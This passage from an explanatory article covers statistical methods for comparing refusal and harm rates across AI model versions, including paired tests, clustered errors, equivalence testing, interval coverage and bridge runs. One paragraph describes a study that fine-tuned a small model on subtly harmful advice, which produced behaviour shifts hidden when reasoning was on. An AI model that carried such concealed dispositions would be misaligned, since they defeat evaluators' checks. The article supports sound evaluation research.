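If b prompts changed from refusal to answer and c changed from answer to refusal, the statistic for McNemar's test, which the *RefusalBench* researchers used, is:

(c − b)² / (b + c)

The statistic is 20² / 30, or 13.3, with few changes and 20² / 200, or 2.0, with many. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value of at least 13.3 would occur about three times in 10,000, and a value of at least 2.0 about 16% of the time. The same two-point rise is therefore strong evidence of a real change in the first case and weak evidence in the second.

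*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package, puts more weight on confidence intervals for differences than on significance tests. An interval also shows how large the change could be. For n prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n, where b and c are the numbers of prompts whose result changed in each direction. For example, a difference of 2 percentage points could have a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points if few prompts changed result, or −0.8 to 4.8 points if many did.

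An analyst who had only the two rates would get an interval of −0.7 to 4.7 points in both cases. Pairing doesn't help in the second case because the versions share only 10 refusals, and two unrelated models with these rates would share about 12 by chance. Successive versions of a model probably agree much more than that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore recommends publishing the correlation between two models' scores, which readers can use in this formula:

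SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

With few changes, the correlation is 0.85, which reduces the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.54. A developer could publish the correlation without revealing any prompts.

The McNemar statistic is unreliable when very few labels change, which is common for harm rates. If five prompts turned harmful and none turned harmless, the statistic would be 5.0, with a p-value of about 0.025. The exact probability of all five changes going in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the approximation overstates the evidence.

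Some labels would change even if the evaluator ran the old version twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. The closest earlier counterpart Kaplan found is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study of ChatGPT, where repeat runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At those rates, 28 or 70 labels would change in a 1,000-prompt test without any new version. McNemar's test allows for such changes if they are random. But if the null test finds a clear shift in one direction, something other than the model version must have changed between the runs.

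### Prompts that aren't independent

Suppose the 1,000 prompts are really 200 requests, each in five languages. The 30 changes in the first case could then come from just six requests that changed in every language, five towards refusal and one away from it. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up the changes within each request before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over requests of (Σ (d − d̄))² )

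Here d is 1 for a prompt that changed to a refusal, −1 for one that changed to an answer, and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the average of d. The standard error rises from 0.54 to 1.22 points, and the 95% interval is now −0.4 to 4.4. An exact test on the six requests gives a p-value of 0.22, so the evidence no longer looks strong.

The correction can be just as large in real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that the corrected standard error was 1.9 times the usual one for MGSM, a maths test that translates each question into many languages, and 3.05 times for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. Kaplan's test has six paraphrases of most questions, and the analysis treats each set as one unit.

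Alternatively, a mixed model gives each prompt its own baseline and estimates the version's effect relative to that baseline. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used one because the study put each prompt to AI models repeatedly under different conditions. In the language example, the mixed model would also need a baseline for each request.

### Testing many subgroups

If an evaluator tests 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significantly different. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a subgroup needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real changes easier to miss.

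The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. With 20 subgroups, the evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on, and flags everything up to the last one that falls below its limit. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the method flags three subgroups. Bonferroni would flag one, and an uncorrected analysis would flag four. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of flagged subgroups will be false alarms on average.

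The better correction depends on the claim. A developer looking for problems to investigate can accept a few false alarms, but one who claims that no subgroup got worse needs limits that hold for all subgroups at once.

Evaluators also have to decide which tests to include when correcting for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method to its main tests but not to its separate analyses of each benchmark, which it labelled exploratory. This is reasonable as long as readers treat the uncorrected results as leads to follow up.

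In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, but two of the seven showed clear shifts. Kaplan chose those two for the main study and wrote new questions for them, so chance results from the preliminary run couldn't also count as confirmation.

### Showing that a change is small

A non-significant result may mean that the versions behave alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Equivalence testing, which Gringras applied to scaffolds, distinguishes these cases by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin set in advance. The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and one to rule out a fall larger than the margin.

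Suppose both versions refuse 100 of 1,000 prompts, so the observed difference is zero, and the equivalence margin is ±2 points. If 15 labels changed in each direction, the 90% interval is ±0.9 points, and the versions are equivalent by this standard. If 100 changed in each direction, the interval is ±2.3 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence. A change can also be statistically significant but small. In the first McNemar example, the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9 points, which would fit within a margin of ±3 points.

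Finding no changes still leaves some uncertainty. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same subset of 141 prompts. When none of n independent prompts changes, the 95% upper limit for the true share of prompts that change is about 3/n, or 2% here. The prompts came in 47 matched sets, so 3/47, or about 6%, is a more cautious limit.

The judge's errors can make two versions appear equivalent when they are not, because they shrink a real difference even when the error rates are the same for both versions. If the judge has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, a real change of 3 points appears as 1.8 points, which falls within an equivalence margin of ±2 points.

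An equivalence result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three quarters. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew. A comparison should therefore cover every reasoning setting that users can choose. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in two small open-weight models, so the result doesn't show how often commercial updates have similar hidden effects.

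### When a 95% interval covers less than 95%

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, but the usual methods don't guarantee this for every quantity. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies this problem in simulated classifiers that predict a yes-or-no outcome for people in two groups. It examines whether auditors can reliably tell if updating a classifier has widened or narrowed the gap between the groups.

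They compared each updated classifier with the original, which they kept unchanged, on the same labelled cases. For the true positive rate, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. The target is the average change in the size of that gap over T = 10 reporting periods:

D = (1/T) × Σ (|gap of updated model| − |gap of original model|)

One setting used 20 simulated update histories, each audited 100 times with 1,250 observations per reporting period. An audit was conclusive if its interval lay entirely above 0.5 percentage points, entirely below −0.5, or entirely between those values.

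Every audit had two intervals, both calculated by resampling its data 10,000 times. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates. The basic interval flips the percentile interval around the original estimate. If the estimated change is −2 points and the percentile interval runs from −3.4 to 0.2, the basic interval runs from −4.2 to −0.6. Both are 3.6 points wide, but the auditor can report a reduction only with the basic interval, because the percentile interval includes zero.

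| 2,000 audits | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interval contains the true value | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Share of conclusions that were wrong | 3.7% | 10.3% |

Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were false claims that the gap had narrowed. An auditor who chose the basic interval because it gave more definite answers would also have made more false claims.

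The percentile interval isn't always reliable either. Taking absolute values tends to exaggerate small gaps, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. In a controlled example, the original classifier had no gap and the updated one had a gap of 5 points, but the average estimated change was only about 3 points. The percentile interval contained the true value in 12% of those audits. Averaging over ten periods made the estimates less variable but didn't change the bias.

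These coverage figures don't apply to an ordinary comparison of two harm rates, because the difference between two rates involves no absolute values and so doesn't have this bias. A standard paired interval should work reasonably well if enough labels changed. Ceross and Zhu also studied only logistic regression, a simple classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, whereas language models vary between runs. They assumed that the labels were correct, but judges make mistakes when labeling outputs.

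The bias does matter when an evaluator asks whether an update made refusal rates more equal across languages or demographic groups. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts about each of two groups, and the test has 100 prompts per group. The average observed gap would be about 3.4 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero. The observed rate in the worst subgroup is similarly biased upward. For such measures, an evaluator should simulate data with a known answer and check how often the chosen interval contains it.

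### Bridge runs

When both the model and the pipeline have changed, an evaluator can separate their effects with a bridge run, which scores the old and new versions with both the old and new pipelines. Suppose the harm rates are:

| | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 6% | 10% |
| Version 2 | 4% | 8% |

In the bridge run, version 2 has a rate 2 points lower than version 1 with either pipeline, and the new pipeline raises the rate by 4 points for either version. These two effects together explain why the originally published rates rose by 2 points, from 6% for version 1 to 8% for version 2. Comparing only the published rates would lead someone to conclude that the model had become less safe.

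The effects may not separate so neatly. In the next table, the published rates are the same, but the other two have changed:

| | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 6% | 7% |
| Version 2 | 3% | 8% |

Suppose version 2's harm rate is 3 points lower than version 1's with the old pipeline but 1 point higher with the new one. Statisticians call this difference between the two changes an interaction, and here it is 1 − (−3) = 4 points. The average change is a fall of 1 point, which doesn't match the result from either pipeline. The evaluator should report both changes and investigate why they conflict. Perhaps the new pipeline adds disguised requests that version 2 handles badly, or perhaps the new judge misclassifies version 2's responses because of their style. Human labels could help decide between these explanations.

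Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. With 1,000 separate prompts for each rate, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 1 to 7 points, and the interval for the model's 1-point rise runs from −1.3 to 3.3. This evaluator could conclude that the change between versions depends on the pipeline, but not that version 2 is worse on the new pipeline. Using the same prompts for every combination of version and pipeline would usually narrow both intervals.

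Whether version and pipeline interact can also depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as ratios. In the first table, the new pipeline raises both versions' rates by the same number of percentage points, but it multiplies version 1's rate by 1.7 and version 2's by 2.

Anthropic's system cards include over-refusal results for Opus 4.5 on both the old and new tests, but for Opus 4.6 only on the new one. Running Opus 4.6 on the old test would show whether its lower over-refusal rate depends on the new prompts.

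The data for all four cells should come from about the same time if possible. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Published bridge runs for harm rates are hard to find, but there is a close counterpart in capability testing. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test. If every result had changed by the same factor, the slope of new results against old on logarithmic scales would be 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, if one model's time horizon was twice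 another's on the old test, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, so no single conversion factor would work.

Costa estimates that a comparison with seven models could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The recommended remedy is for developers to choose a panel of models that covers the range of earlier scores and run it through both versions whenever a test changes. A harm evaluator could keep a few open-weight models for this.

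### When the old model is no longer available

Saved answers can still cover all four combinations of model version and judge when the old version is no longer available, provided the judge is the only part of the test pipeline that has changed. The evaluator has the old and new judges label both versions' answers. If the old judge is also unavailable, the new judge can label all the answers, which gives a fair comparison between versions to the extent that its errors are similar on both. Saved answers also allow a paired analysis, standardisation, and a correction for judge errors based on human labels.

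If the prompts have changed, the evaluator can compare the two model versions on the prompts that appear in both sets. If the system prompt or scaffold has changed, an evaluator who kept the old one can run the new model with it. But the evaluator cannot tell from old answers how the old model would have responded to new prompts, a new system prompt or extra attempts.

Estimating that missing cell requires assuming no interaction. In the second table, version 2's rate rises by 5 points with the new pipeline, so this assumption would put version 1's rate with the new pipeline at 11% (6% plus 5 points). The true figure is 7%. With the new pipeline, version 2 would then seem 3 points safer than version 1, although it is 1 point worse. Other old models that are still available can help show whether the assumption is plausible.

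The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs, the judge's logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, and all settings.

### What official guidance asks for

The Network's July 2026 guidance recommends reporting standard errors or intervals with every result, running several trials per prompt, and, where possible, calculating beforehand how many prompts the test needs. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so it doesn't cover how to decide whether two versions differ.

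In its February 2026 report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a result is about a fixed set of questions or the larger population of questions. The usual formula, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives valid intervals for the population but unnecessarily wide ones for the fixed set. NIST tested mixed models on results from 22 frontier models and often got narrower intervals, though these models require more assumptions. NIST also released separate draft guidance on benchmark practices in January 2026, which is voluntary.

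The UK AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a framework for analysing evaluations with small samples and several levels of grouping, such as repeated runs within tasks. The institute argues that conventional analysis is often inadequate for such data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this with a comparison of methods. Analyses that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models seem to differ when they don't. Resampling whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data.

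Evaluators don't seem to follow this advice consistently. *evalci* (2026), which presents another software package, says published evaluations have largely left out error bars. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters* describes models like those in HiBayES as "largely absent" from AI evaluation. Both papers have tools to promote, and neither statement is a count of published evaluations. Kaplan cites Messing's more specific finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

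Published error bars can also be too narrow, as in *RefusalBench* and probably Anthropic's system cards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that Meta's intervals for reading-comprehension tests in its Llama 3 report are probably too narrow as well, because they don't account for several questions sharing a passage.
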